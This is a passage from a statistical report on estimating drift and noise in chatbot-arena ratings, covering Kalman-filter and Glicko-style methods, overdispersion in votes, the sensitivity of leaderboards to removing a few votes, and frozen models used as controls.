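In an invented example, model A leads model B by 0.10 log-odds, or 17 Arena points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The next week brings 400 decisive votes between them, and A wins 58%. By themselves, these votes imply a gap of

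ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.323, or 56 points

with a standard error of 1/√(400 × 0.58 × 0.42) = 0.101. If neither model drifts, the variance of the old estimate is 0.05² = 0.0025 and that of the votes is 0.0103. The new votes therefore get a weight of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0103), or about 20%, and the estimated gap becomes

0.10 + 0.196 × (0.323 − 0.10) = 0.144, or 25 points

If each model's strength drifts with a standard deviation of 0.03 a week, the variance of the gap grows by 0.03² for each model, to 0.0043, before the new votes arrive. The weight of the new votes then rises to 30%, and the estimate moves to 29 points.

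| Assumed weekly drift per model | Weight of the new votes | New estimate of the gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25 points | 8 points |
| 0.03 log-odds (5 points) | 30% | 29 | 10 |
| 0.10 log-odds (17 points) | 69% | 44 | 15 |

The votes are the same in all three rows, so the differences in how far the rating moves come only from the assumed drift. Anyone who publishes ratings from such a model should also publish τ.

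Smoothing then revises the previous week's estimate. With a drift of 0.03, the correction factor is the old variance divided by the widened one, 0.0025 / 0.0043 = 0.58. The estimate therefore moves 58% of the way from 17 points to 29, landing at 24.

The example also shows how EM re-estimates the drift. Between the two weeks, the smoothed gap changes by 0.028, or 0.0008 when squared. EM adds 0.0016 because the strengths in both weeks are still uncertain. The total of about 0.0023 is higher than the 0.0018 assumed at the start, so the estimated drift rises from 0.030 to 0.034 per model. Without the added term, it would have fallen to 0.019. An analyst who judges drift by how much a smoothed curve moves leaves out this uncertainty and will underestimate the drift.

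### Estimates from past votes and from all votes

The first three steps produce *filtered* estimates, which use only the votes up to that week. *Smoothed* estimates also use later votes, so they are usually more precise and react less to a single surprising result. Duffield and colleagues show both for Argentina at the 2022 football World Cup, which it won after losing to low-ranked Saudi Arabia. Argentina's filtered rating fell sharply after the defeat, while its smoothed rating was steadier because it also used the later wins.

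Filtered and smoothed ratings are identical for the latest week because there are no later votes, so a current leaderboard can only show filtered ratings. Smoothed ratings are better for showing how an alias changed over time, but new votes will keep revising them.

Forecast tests must use filtered estimates. A smoothed rating for March already contains information from April's votes, so testing it on those votes would overstate the model's accuracy.

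### What the algorithms estimate and cost

Szczecinski and Tihon (2021) show in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are simplified versions of this loop, all of which follow from an approximate Kalman filter. A Kalman filter's predict, widen and update steps are exact if the measurement errors are normally distributed. Votes are wins and losses, so the filter has to approximate their likelihood with a normal curve.

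| Method | What it estimates | Cost | How it sets the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glicko | A strength and standard error for each model | Small and fixed for each vote | The analyst tries several values |
| TrueSkill Through Time | The same, with smoothing built in | Small and fixed for each vote, plus backward passes | Maximum likelihood |
| Approximate Kalman filter | The same and, if wanted, the correlations between models' errors | As above, or more for each vote with correlations | EM or a search over values |
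| Full Bayesian sampling | A full distribution for every strength and for the drift | Thousands of passes through the data | Estimates it together with the strengths |

Glicko and TrueSkill save time by treating the errors in the models' ratings as independent. Szczecinski and Tihon explain that this is necessary when rating thousands of chess players or millions of video gamers. An arena has only a few hundred models, so an analyst can keep the correlations, and they affect the results. Suppose two models' ratings each have a standard error of 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both models mostly faced the same opponents. The gap between the ratings has a standard error of 10 points, but a method that ignores the correlation would give about 14.

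If rating errors are treated as independent, a vote between two models also changes only their two ratings. Szczecinski and Tihon find it slightly counter-intuitive for a game to affect players who were not in it. But many pairs of models on an arena are rarely compared directly, so ranking one against the other depends on votes against shared opponents.

Full sampling is slower but still feasible. The public log covers 129 models and 68 weeks, so there are at most 8,772 weekly strengths to estimate, about as many as in the baseball model of Lopez and colleagues. Without style terms, the analyst can also replace individual votes with win totals for each pair, week and left–right order. The main advantage of sampling is that it shows how uncertain the drift is, whereas the other methods usually fix τ at one value and treat it as known.

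Duffield and colleagues fitted the faster methods to women's tennis matches from 2019 to 2021 and used them to predict the matches of 2022. They scored the predictions by log loss, which is lower when a method gives higher probabilities to the actual results. Giving each player a 50% chance scores 0.693. Elo, Glicko and the approximate Kalman filter all scored between 0.635 and 0.636, while TrueSkill2, a later relative of TrueSkill Through Time, scored 0.668. The researchers suspect that TrueSkill2's approximation distorted the likelihood and led EM to poor values for the drift and the starting variance. If so, a good value for the drift mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

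They recommend the approximate Kalman filter where speed matters most. For an arena, it makes sense to use the filter while trying out different versions of the model and full sampling for the final one.

### Recovering known drift from simulated votes

The true drift of a real alias is unknown, so an analyst cannot check an estimate against it. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true values, generates votes from them and tests whether the fit recovers those values.

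The simulation should keep the real schedule, so that each pair of models meets as often in each week as it did in the real data, and replace only the winners. The analyst assigns each model a true strength, moves the aliases' strengths by a known drift, draws a winner for each vote from the resulting probabilities, and refits the model. After 200 repetitions, the analyst can compare the average estimate with the true value and count how often the 95% intervals contain that value.

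The fit should also recover how much of a change is due to drift and how much to noise, and these shares depend on the interval. Suppose an alias's weekly ratings have a standard error of 11 points and its strength drifts by 5 points a week:

| Interval between two weekly ratings | Variance from drift | Variance from noise | Share from drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 25 | 242 | 9% |
| 25 weeks | 625 | 242 | 72% |

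If the fitted drift were 3 points a week instead of 5, the second share would be 48%. Differences in skill between models need a similar check. If true strengths have a standard deviation of 50 points, skill should account for about 95% of the variance between models' ratings in any one week.

Holý and Zouhar ran this kind of test on their ranking model, using 100,000 simulated datasets for each combination of competitors and periods. The hardest setting to recover was the one that controls how far a surprising result moves a competitor's strength. With 20 competitors and 20 periods, the average error was 0.12 on a true value of 0.4, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. With 30 competitors and 100 periods, the error fell to 0.02 and the intervals contained the true value 92% of the time. The public arena log covers only 16 months, so intervals for drift based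 on monthly steps may also be too narrow. Weekly steps would give more periods but would still cover the same 16 months.

Singh and colleagues also simulated arena votes with known strengths, but they refitted them only with constant strengths. A test of a state-space model should include several kinds of change:

- no drift at all, to see how much the fit finds anyway
- one sudden jump, as when a provider replaces a system overnight
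- extra variation from voters and prompts that the fit leaves out

Understated standard errors can create false drift. If the true standard error of each weekly rating is 14 points but the fit assumes 11, a comparison of two ratings 25 weeks apart will on average imply a drift of about 2.4 points a week in a model that never changed.

### Zero estimates, sparse weeks and priors

The estimated drift is often exactly zero even when the true drift is not. For the alias above, the weekly drift variance can be estimated simply by squaring the difference between the two ratings 25 weeks apart, subtracting the 242 expected from noise, and dividing by 25. If the squared difference is below 242, the result is negative, and since a variance cannot be negative, the best estimate is zero. This would happen about 40% of the time, even though the alias drifts by 5 points a week.

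If the drift variance is estimated as zero, the model holds the alias's skill constant, attributes all its changes to noise, and gives its current rating too narrow a margin. One remedy is to estimate a single drift variance for several aliases. With ten aliases of this kind, the chance of a zero estimate falls to about 1%, provided their drifts and errors are independent. But a stable alias and a volatile one then get the same τ.

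An estimate of zero drift is also weak evidence that there was no drift. Suppose the two ratings differ by 15 points. The best estimate of the drift is zero, but the observed difference is only 1.35 times as probable with no drift as with a drift of 5 points a week, and 2.2 times as probable as with a drift of 10. With so little evidence, the result depends heavily on the *prior*, the range of drift that the analyst considered plausible before seeing the votes. The analyst should therefore refit with the prior's typical drift halved and doubled, and report any conclusion that changes.

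Weeks with few votes cause a related problem. If the worked update had used 20 votes instead of 400, those votes would have had a weight of about 2%, and the new estimate would have almost matched the prediction. Over a run of such weeks, the smoothed curve is close to a straight line between the better-measured weeks on either side. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence of stability, so a graph of strengths should also show the number of votes.

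Most of the sparse weeks in the public log are in 2023, so a drift estimate from the whole log mainly describes 2024. The earlier months may have been different. On pairs of frozen models, Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models. An analyst should fit 2024 separately to check whether the early months drive the result.

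### Choosing a model by predicting later votes

A model whose strengths change over time can always fit past votes at least as well as one with constant strengths. Part of any improvement may come from fitting noise, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra flexibility.

Holý and Zouhar did this for the final rankings of 22 ice hockey World Championships. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves but adds a penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better.

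| Rule for team strengths | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −625.8 | 1,299.6 |
| Random walk | −625.4 | 1,300.9 |
| Return to a team's own long-run level | −611.2 | 1,274.4 |

The random walk fitted hardly better than constant strengths and had a slightly worse AIC. The hockey teams did change, but they tended to return to their usual level, which a random walk does not capture. If Holý and Zouhar had tried only constant strengths and a random walk, they might have concluded that the teams barely change. The same could happen on an arena if aliases change in a few large jumps, so an analyst should also test a rule that allows jumps before concluding that strengths are constant.

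AIC measures how well a model fits the results it was fitted to. A more direct test is to predict later votes. The analyst fits both models to all votes up to the end of a given week, predicts the winners of the next week's decisive votes, and repeats this through the log. The model with the lower average log loss predicts better. To keep the test fair, the analyst should choose τ using an early part of the log and score only the weeks after it.

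Such a test needs many votes. If a constant rating is wrong by 40 points and the moving one is right, the moving rating's expected advantage in log loss reaches twice its standard error after about 1,200 votes between evenly matched models. For an error of 10 points, this takes about 19,000 votes. Votes on frozen models dilute the comparison, because both rating models give them constant strengths. About 30% of votes in the log involve at least one alias, and the analyst should score these separately.

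### Published fits to arena votes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a state-space model of arena votes with an estimate of the innovation variance. Fang and colleagues surveyed recent work on the Bradley–Terry model in September 2026. They mention time-varying strengths in one sentence, citing general methods from 1994 to 2020. They discuss arena rankings separately and give no time-varying example there.

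The closest published work is the forecast test Tang and colleagues used to study ties. The table shows the percentage of decisive votes that each of their four rating systems, with ties included in the updates, predicted correctly on two of the three sets of votes.

| System | Models with web search (24,000 votes) | Models that answer questions about images (30,000 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 60.7% | 65.6% |
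| Online Bradley–Terry | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| TrueSkill | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Glicko-2 | 65.3% | 69.6% |

On the third set, 106,000 votes on text models, the last three systems scored between 60.9% and 61.5%. Only Elo scored clearly worse, though it uses nearly the same formula as online Bradley–Terry. Both update a rating by a fixed step size times the difference between the actual and expected result, so Elo's step size is a likely reason for its poor score. A large step has much the same effect as assuming a large drift, because each new vote moves the rating further.

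Tang and colleagues were studying ties, so they did not smooth the ratings, compare moving strengths with constant ones or report how much the models drifted. Glicko-2 keeps a volatility for each competitor, which describes how erratically its strength changes, but they did not publish the volatilities for the AI models. Their accuracy measure is also less sensitive than log loss, because it counts a correct prediction the same whether the system gave it a probability of 51% or 90%.

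Other studies have used parts of the procedure. Bakshi and colleagues scored each model in the public log separately for each week, but only to check that timing did not explain another result. They did not link one week's score to the next, so their fit cannot separate drift from noise. Chen and colleagues gave each frozen model one constant rating. As a check, they estimated the ratings from alternate weeks and applied them to the weeks in between. The trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was close to zero in 2024, at 0.01 percentage points a month.

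Two other papers consider rating systems in which the uncertainty of each rating can change. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) discusses Glicko for comparing language models because new models have played few games, so their ratings need wider margins of error. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies Glicko and TrueSkill to benchmark results, and includes a TrueSkill setting for drift. In its Glicko version, each period is one attempt at a benchmark question, so a change between periods does not measure how a model changes over weeks or months.

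Lu and colleagues avoid the need for an innovation variance by estimating strengths at each date from the results around it, giving less weight to those further away. The analyst still has to choose how quickly the weights fall, which has a similar effect to choosing τ. With a narrow window, the estimates follow real changes quickly but also follow noise. The method could provide a useful check on a state-space model fitted to the public log. An analyst could fit that model with *abile*, the open-source Python package that Duffield and colleagues released with their paper.

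## Measuring the noise in the votes

Understating the noise in votes creates false drift, so an analyst needs a realistic measure of it. The simplest assumption is that every vote between two models is a toss of the same weighted coin. Real votes also depend on what the models happened to write, what the visitor asked and who the visitor was.

### Four layers in one vote

Suppose model A wins 60% of its decisive votes against model B. Any single vote could have gone the other way for four reasons:

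| Layer | What could have been different | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The same person's choice between the same two answers | Asking that person again |
| Answer | The text each model generated | Several answers from each model to one prompt |
| Prompt | The task on which the models met | Several votes on each of many prompts |
| Voter | The person who judged | Several people judging the same answers |

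A decisive vote has only two outcomes. If model A wins a share p of the votes, each vote has a variance of p × (1 − p), which leaves no separate noise variance to estimate. Football scores do have a separate variance, since two leagues can have the same average margin but very different rates of upsets, and a statistician can estimate it from the spread of the scores.

If model A has a 60% chance of beating model B on every prompt, the variance of a single vote is 0.24. If A instead has a 90% chance on half the prompts and a 30% chance on the other half, it still wins 60% overall and the variance is still 0.24, but 0.09 of it now comes from differences between prompts. With one vote per prompt, the data look the same in both cases, however many votes the platform collects.

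Repeated votes can distinguish the two cases. Two people who vote on the same prompt, each with fresh answers, pick the same model 52% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Half of that 0.18 difference is the 0.09 that comes from prompts.

Bakshi and colleagues point out that arena votes offer little repetition because people judge each prompt only once. Popular prompts do recur, but they are not typical of what people ask. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers. It avoids this problem by assigning three judges to a random share of comparisons when it creates them. If it instead used comparisons that happened to attract several judges, short and popular tasks would be overrepresented.

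Kovuru and Jannu illustrate Fleiss' kappa with eight invented comparisons, three unanimous and five split two to one. Any two judges agree 58% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieve, which here is about a third.

Bakshi and colleagues used MultiPref, a real dataset with repeated judgments, as a check. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each of its 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. An analyst could use these ratings to estimate how much people disagree about the same answers, though recruited raters may differ from visitors to a public website.

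### The standard error of a close gap

If two models are nearly equal and the votes are independent, the standard error of their gap follows from the number of votes between them. A's share of n decisive votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.5/√n at even odds. Near even odds, a change of 0.01 in the share changes the log-odds by 0.04, so the standard error in log-odds is four times as large, or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Arena points:

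standard error of the gap ≈ 347/√n points

For two evenly matched models, the standard error is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 points after 10,000. Kovuru and Jannu derive the corresponding 95% margin, 681/√n for n votes. They also note that votes are less informative when one model is much stronger. If the stronger model has a 90% chance of winning each vote, the standard error after 1,000 votes is 18 points.

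Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text table by 7 points in November 2026. Reducing the margin of error to 7 points would take about 9,500 decisive votes between the top two models. With that many votes, a true 7-point lead would have only an even chance of being detected as statistically significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 19,000 votes.

Most evidence about how two models compare comes from their votes against other opponents, which give less precision per vote than direct matchups. If each model has 1,000 votes against well-measured rivals, the gap between the two has a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 11 for 1,000 direct votes between them.

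### More variation than independent votes allow

Votes often vary more than this formula assumes, which is called *overdispersion*. Bakshi and colleagues compared the wins in each pair of models with the number their Bradley–Terry fit predicted. The squared difference for each pair, divided by the variance that independent votes would have, should average about 1 after a correction for the number of fitted ratings. The average was 1.71 in the 2024 log and 1.13 in the 2025 release.

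The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of the ratio, which is 1.31 for 2024 and 1.06 for 2025:

| Decisive votes | Independent votes | Ratio of 1.13 | Ratio of 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 points | 37 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

With the 2024 ratio, 1,000 votes are worth about as much as 585 independent ones.

The two ratios may reflect the same underlying problem. The 2024 data have about 430 decisive votes per pair, and the 2025 data roughly 90. Suppose each pair's true log-odds differ from the fitted ones by a fixed amount, with a standard deviation of d. The expected ratio is then about

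1 + n × p(1 − p) × d²

where n is the number of votes per pair. If p(1 − p) is about 0.22, both ratios imply a d of 0.08 to 0.09 log-odds, or about 14 to 15 Arena points. In this rough calculation, the 2024 ratio is higher mainly because more votes per pair make the same errors easier to detect.

If this is right, part of the overdispersion is a lasting error in the rating model, and more votes will not reduce it. The fitted gap for a pair with 10,000 direct votes could still be 14 points off. The pair's own record would be accurate, so an analyst should check the fitted gap against it. The errors partly cancel in a model's overall rating. Over 50 opponents with equal numbers of votes, independent errors of 14 points average out to about 2 points.

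### Repeated votes by one person

Someone who likes long answers will favour the same models again and again. If each person casts m votes, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten votes per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which raises a standard error of 11 points to 13. The effect is larger if a few people vote very often. If 1,000 votes come from five people who cast 100 each and 500 people who cast one each, the standard error rises to about 20 points.

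An analyst can compute the margin without knowing ρ. Kovuru and Jannu use a sandwich formula that adds up each judge's differences between actual and predicted results before computing the variance. If one judge's differences mostly point the same way, the margin grows. The method needs many judges, and they publish no interval unless the judges outnumber the rating parameters. For the Arena log, the analyst can group votes by voter code.

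This correction matters more for a model's overall rating than for a single pair of models, because the platform rarely shows one person the same pair many times. It also overlaps with the overdispersion ratio, which already includes any correlation between votes on the same pair. Applying both in full would count some of the noise twice.

### Arena's published margins

Arena says the code behind its leaderboards calculates confidence intervals with a closed-form formula. The text table has shown a margin of ±4 for a model with 43,925 votes and ±10 for one with 3,995. For independent votes at even odds, the simple formula gives ±3.2 and ±10.8. The figures are unlikely to match exactly, because the vote totals probably include ties and Arena reweights the votes. But the ±10 margin appears to include no allowance for overdispersion. At the 2024 ratio, the margin would be about ±14.

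A correction of this size can change conclusions about models with close ratings. In the earlier example of an 8-point lead with a margin of 7.8, multiplying the margin by 1.31 raises it to 10.2, and the lead is no longer significant. Wider margins would also widen Arena's rank spreads and produce more ties.

### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Benchmarks make it easier to separate the layers, because a program can ask a model the same question many times and grade every answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of graded answers to divide the variance of benchmark scores into two parts:

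total variance = data variance + prediction variance

*Data variance* comes from which questions the benchmark includes, and *prediction variance* comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Averaging many answers per question reduces prediction variance but not data variance.

In comparisons between models, prediction noise, which comes from the models' answers, was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. It was about a sixth as large in a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks.

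Wang also calculated how much an evaluator gains from comparing models on the same questions and averaging repeated answers. HumanEval has only 164 programming questions. For two models that each solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 percentage points | 11 |
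| Different questions, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Arenas already have the benefit of comparing models on the same prompt, but each vote uses only one answer per model, so they get no benefit from averaging. Showing visitors several answers per model would help only if much of the noise in votes comes from variation in each model's answers, and votes on single answers aren't enough to determine whether it does.

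Wang's results also show why the total variance can't tell us how much noise each layer contributes. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At 0.8, most of the noise came from the answers, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, but the total stayed the same.

The ratios of a half and a sixth should not be applied to arena votes, because Wang tested only benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong, so the results include no disagreement between voters. The method could still work for an arena if the arena collected several answers per prompt and several judgments per pair of answers.

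Wang also criticises leaderboards that give each model a single error bar. Two similar models may succeed and fail on the same questions, so the difference between them is less noisy than either model's difference from a third. This is another reason to keep the correlations from the fit and calculate a margin of error for each difference.

### Random votes shrink the gaps

Noise can also bias the ratings themselves, as in the example of Arena's September 2025 filter. Suppose A's true lead over B is 100 points, so it wins 64% of careful votes. If a fifth of all votes are coin tosses, A wins

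0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 50% = 61.2%

which corresponds to a lead of only 79 points. More votes would narrow the margin around 79, not move the estimate back to 100. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more:

| True gap | With 10% random votes | With 20% random votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 90 | 79 |
| 200 | 176 | 154 |
| 400 | 327 | 272 |

If the share of random votes rises from 10% to 20% between two months, a 100-point lead appears to shrink by about 10 points. If the scale is anchored to a model in the middle of the table, strong models seem to get worse and weak ones better. This could easily show up in a state-space model as converging skill, even though only the quality of the votes has changed.

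Lopsided pairs give an upper bound on the share of votes that are random. If a fifth of votes are coin tosses, even a perfect model loses 10% of its decisive votes. So if a strong frozen model wins 95% of votes against a weak one, at most 10% of the votes on that pair can be random.

The stronger model's steady share of decisive votes on frozen pairs in 2024 is less conclusive. If random votes had risen from 10% to 20%, that share would have fallen by 1.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of 1.9 points.

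Real differences between prompts also shrink the fitted gap between two models. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points on average, but its lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 174 points. A fit to all the votes then gives a lead of about 83 points. If the prompts become more varied, the fitted lead will shrink further even if the average lead stays at 100.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how careless voting affects rankings. They took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, replaced some with random ones and followed the rankings of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 each moved five places. If random votes only shrank all the rating gaps, the order would mostly stay the same, so these models probably moved because their ratings were close to those of their neighbours.

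Random votes are hard to remove because a careless choice between two good answers looks the same as a considered one. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for careless users instead, by checking whether each person's votes imply a ranking similar to other people's. This would work only for people who vote often, and it could exclude careful voters with unusual tastes.

### When two votes decide first place

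In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the method may miss an even smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

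Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, about 0.003%, moved first place from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the original runner-up had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other.

Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote's effect on a rating depends on how far the result was from the prediction. Removing a loss that the fit gave a 5% chance raises a rating almost twice as much as removing a loss at even odds. But two votes can move a rating based on thousands of votes by only a fraction of a point, so the top two models must have been almost level.

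Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random. The leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the votes, and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%. By a rough calculation, both results imply that its lead over the second-place model was only 6% to 7% of the lead's standard error. With that much sampling error, either model would have had close to an even chance of finishing ahead in a new sample of the same size.

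The two kinds of check can also disagree. Sampling error describes how much a gap would vary between random samples of votes, whereas the removal test deliberately looks for the most damaging votes to remove. Suppose two evenly matched models each have n decisive votes, all against other opponents. Removing one of the leader's wins against an equal opponent lowers its rating by about 347/n points. To erase a lead that is only just significant, someone would have to remove about 2.8 × √n wins:

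| Votes per model | Smallest significant lead | Wins to remove | Share of the leader's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 points | 88 | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 277 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 2,770 | 0.28% |

On a very large arena, removing a fraction of a percent of the votes could reverse a statistically secure lead, so such a small percentage does not by itself show that a lead is due to chance. The number of votes that must be removed is more informative if the analyst compares it with the number expected for a lead of that size.

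Changing the leader required removing more votes when its closest rivals were further behind. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes after leaving out the second-place model, and 63 after leaving out the second- to fifth-place models. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that the expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain the difference. MT-bench compares only six models, so larger gaps between them could also contribute.

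Arena's confidence intervals do not entirely remove the sensitivity. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with ranks based on bootstrap intervals and changed the group of models tied for first by removing 29 votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a stricter test that required the lower model to overtake the higher one with no overlap between their intervals. This took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the scores. On the same set of Chatbot Arena votes, they needed five removals instead of two to change the leader, so the exact number depends on the method.

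Tamara Broderick, the senior author of the first study, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that people may have misclicked or not paid attention. GPT-5.1 also described the two decisive votes as unusual and predicted that most users would prefer the other answer. This does not justify deleting them. A model with a 95% chance of winning should lose one vote in 20, and removing those surprising losses would make its rating too high.

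Individual votes matter more when the periods are shorter. For an AI model with 250 decisive votes in a week, removing ten wins against equal opponents lowers the rating computed from that week's votes alone by about 14 points. If one person cast those ten votes, an analyst could mistake that person's taste for a change in the model.

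## Separating changes in the model from changes in the judging

Frozen models can help distinguish model drift from evaluation drift once a fit has accounted for noise in the votes. If a model's weights stay the same but its rating moves relative to other frozen models by more than noise would explain, the cause must be the voters, the prompts, the platform or the way the provider serves the model. If moving aliases drift more than frozen models, the excess is evidence that providers changed the systems behind those names.

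### Frozen models as a control group

The rating model gives each group its own state equation:

frozen model: θ next month = θ this month + e

moving alias: θ next month = θ this month + e + m

Here e is the change due to the judging and m is the change in the system itself. If e and m are independent, their variances add. The innovation variance of the frozen models then estimates the variance of e, and subtracting it from the innovation variance of the aliases leaves an estimate of the variance of m.

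In an invented example, the monthly innovations have a standard deviation of 4 points for frozen models and 7 for aliases. The standard deviation of model drift is then

√(7² − 4²) = √33 ≈ 5.7 points a month

or about 20 points over a year. Taking 4 from 7 directly would give 3, which is too low. Model drift accounts for 33/49, or about two thirds, of the variance in the aliases' monthly changes.

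These figures describe the aliases as a group and give only a best guess for any single alias. If one alias gains 15 points in a month and the noise in its votes is negligible, the best estimate is that 10 points came from changes in the system and 5 from changes in the judging, each with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

The estimate of model drift also depends on how well the analyst knows the frozen models' drift. If the standard deviation of that drift were 6 points instead of 4, the estimate would fall from 5.7 to 3.6, and at 7 points it would be zero. Full Bayesian sampling handles this uncertainty well, because each draw contains a value for each group and so gives its own value for the difference.

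### When the controls do not match

Evaluation drift that helps every model equally doesn't affect ratings, so e contains only the part that helps some models more than others. The method assumes that this part is as large for aliases as for frozen models.

The assumption that frozen models and aliases experience the same evaluation drift could easily be false in the public log. Of the 106 frozen models that Chen and colleagues identified, 73 have open weights, while most of the aliases are commercial services. If visitors begin to ask for longer programs, the ratings of small open models may fall more than those of large commercial ones, and the control group would then show more evaluation drift than the aliases experienced. Singh and colleagues also found that the platform sampled proprietary models more and removed them less often than open-weight ones, so an analyst could run out of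 suitable controls while the aliases are still collecting votes.

A frozen model may also lose votes as it ages, because visitors ask about events that happened after its training. By contrast, a provider can update the model behind an alias.

Changes in how a company serves a model bias the result the other way. If the company alters the system prompt of a frozen model, the change counts towards e although it is model drift. The analyst then subtracts too much and underestimates the drift of the aliases. Such changes are plausible even for dated versions. Chen and colleagues found that answers from claude-3-opus-20240229 became 3.2% shorter each month and those from gpt-4-0125-preview 4.0% shorter.

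An arena could test for serving effects directly. In October 2025, Arena began removing votes in which a model faced itself. These matches happened very rarely, when the platform briefly served one model from two endpoints. The votes are useless for ranking, but if one endpoint's copy won clearly more than half of them, the difference could only come from how the model was served. With 1,000 decisive votes, the margin of error would be about 22 rating points.

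An analyst who has only the log can run a placebo test by treating the dated commercial versions as if they were aliases and using the open-weight models as controls. The estimated model drift should be zero. If it is 3 points a month, then an estimate of 3 points for the real aliases is weak evidence that those models changed. Matching each alias with frozen models of similar strength, from the same months and if possible the same company, should reduce this false drift.

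The log also has few useful aliases. Only six of its 23 alias names span more than six calendar months, and three of those are sizes of Vicuna, an open model that LMSYS itself upgraded. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest appears only in August 2024, the log's last month. Some of the other names may never have changed, since the class covers every name that *could* point to a new system. An estimate for the group would average the aliases that changed with those that did not.

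### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues used frozen models as controls, but they studied the verdicts and did not estimate drift in each model's strength. They assume that a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches the voter's quality threshold. Rejections for a pair of unchanged models can then rise because voters raise their thresholds or look more closely at the answers, or because the answers are worse, for instance if the prompts have become harder.

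The analysis compared each of the 1,260,967 votes only with votes on the same pair of models, so the arrival of weak new models could not produce a trend. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and by August 2024 it was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level. A direct comparison without a regression also found a rise in all fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

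The standard error of 0.18 accounts for events that affect all votes in the same week. Without that adjustment it would be 0.07, so much of the variation in verdicts comes from weekly changes across the whole platform.

Chen and colleagues then looked for explanations other than the voters. The table shows the monthly rise in several of their tests, all of which still compare votes on the same pair.

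| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 | 0.23 |
| All, adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 0.29 |
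| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within the periods between edits to the voting page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| The same voter code over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| The same voter code on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The rows on voters are the most informative. The trend is slightly larger when each voter is compared with themselves, so it cannot be due only to sceptical newcomers replacing enthusiastic early users. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, so practice on the platform cannot be the whole cause. Practice does seem to contribute, since adjusting for the number of earlier votes lowers the trend within voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month. Voters who had just seen a better model were no harsher on the next pair.

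The evidence on prompts is weaker because the log doesn't include their text. Frequently repeated prompts are the closest thing to a fixed set of tasks, and on them the estimated rise was 1.61 points, with a standard error of 0.96. Chen and colleagues also calculated that, to explain the whole trend, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones under a standard assumption, but only 2.7 times as strongly if prompts could explain as much as a tenth of the variation in verdicts. Harder prompts could therefore account for some of the rise, though probably not most of it.

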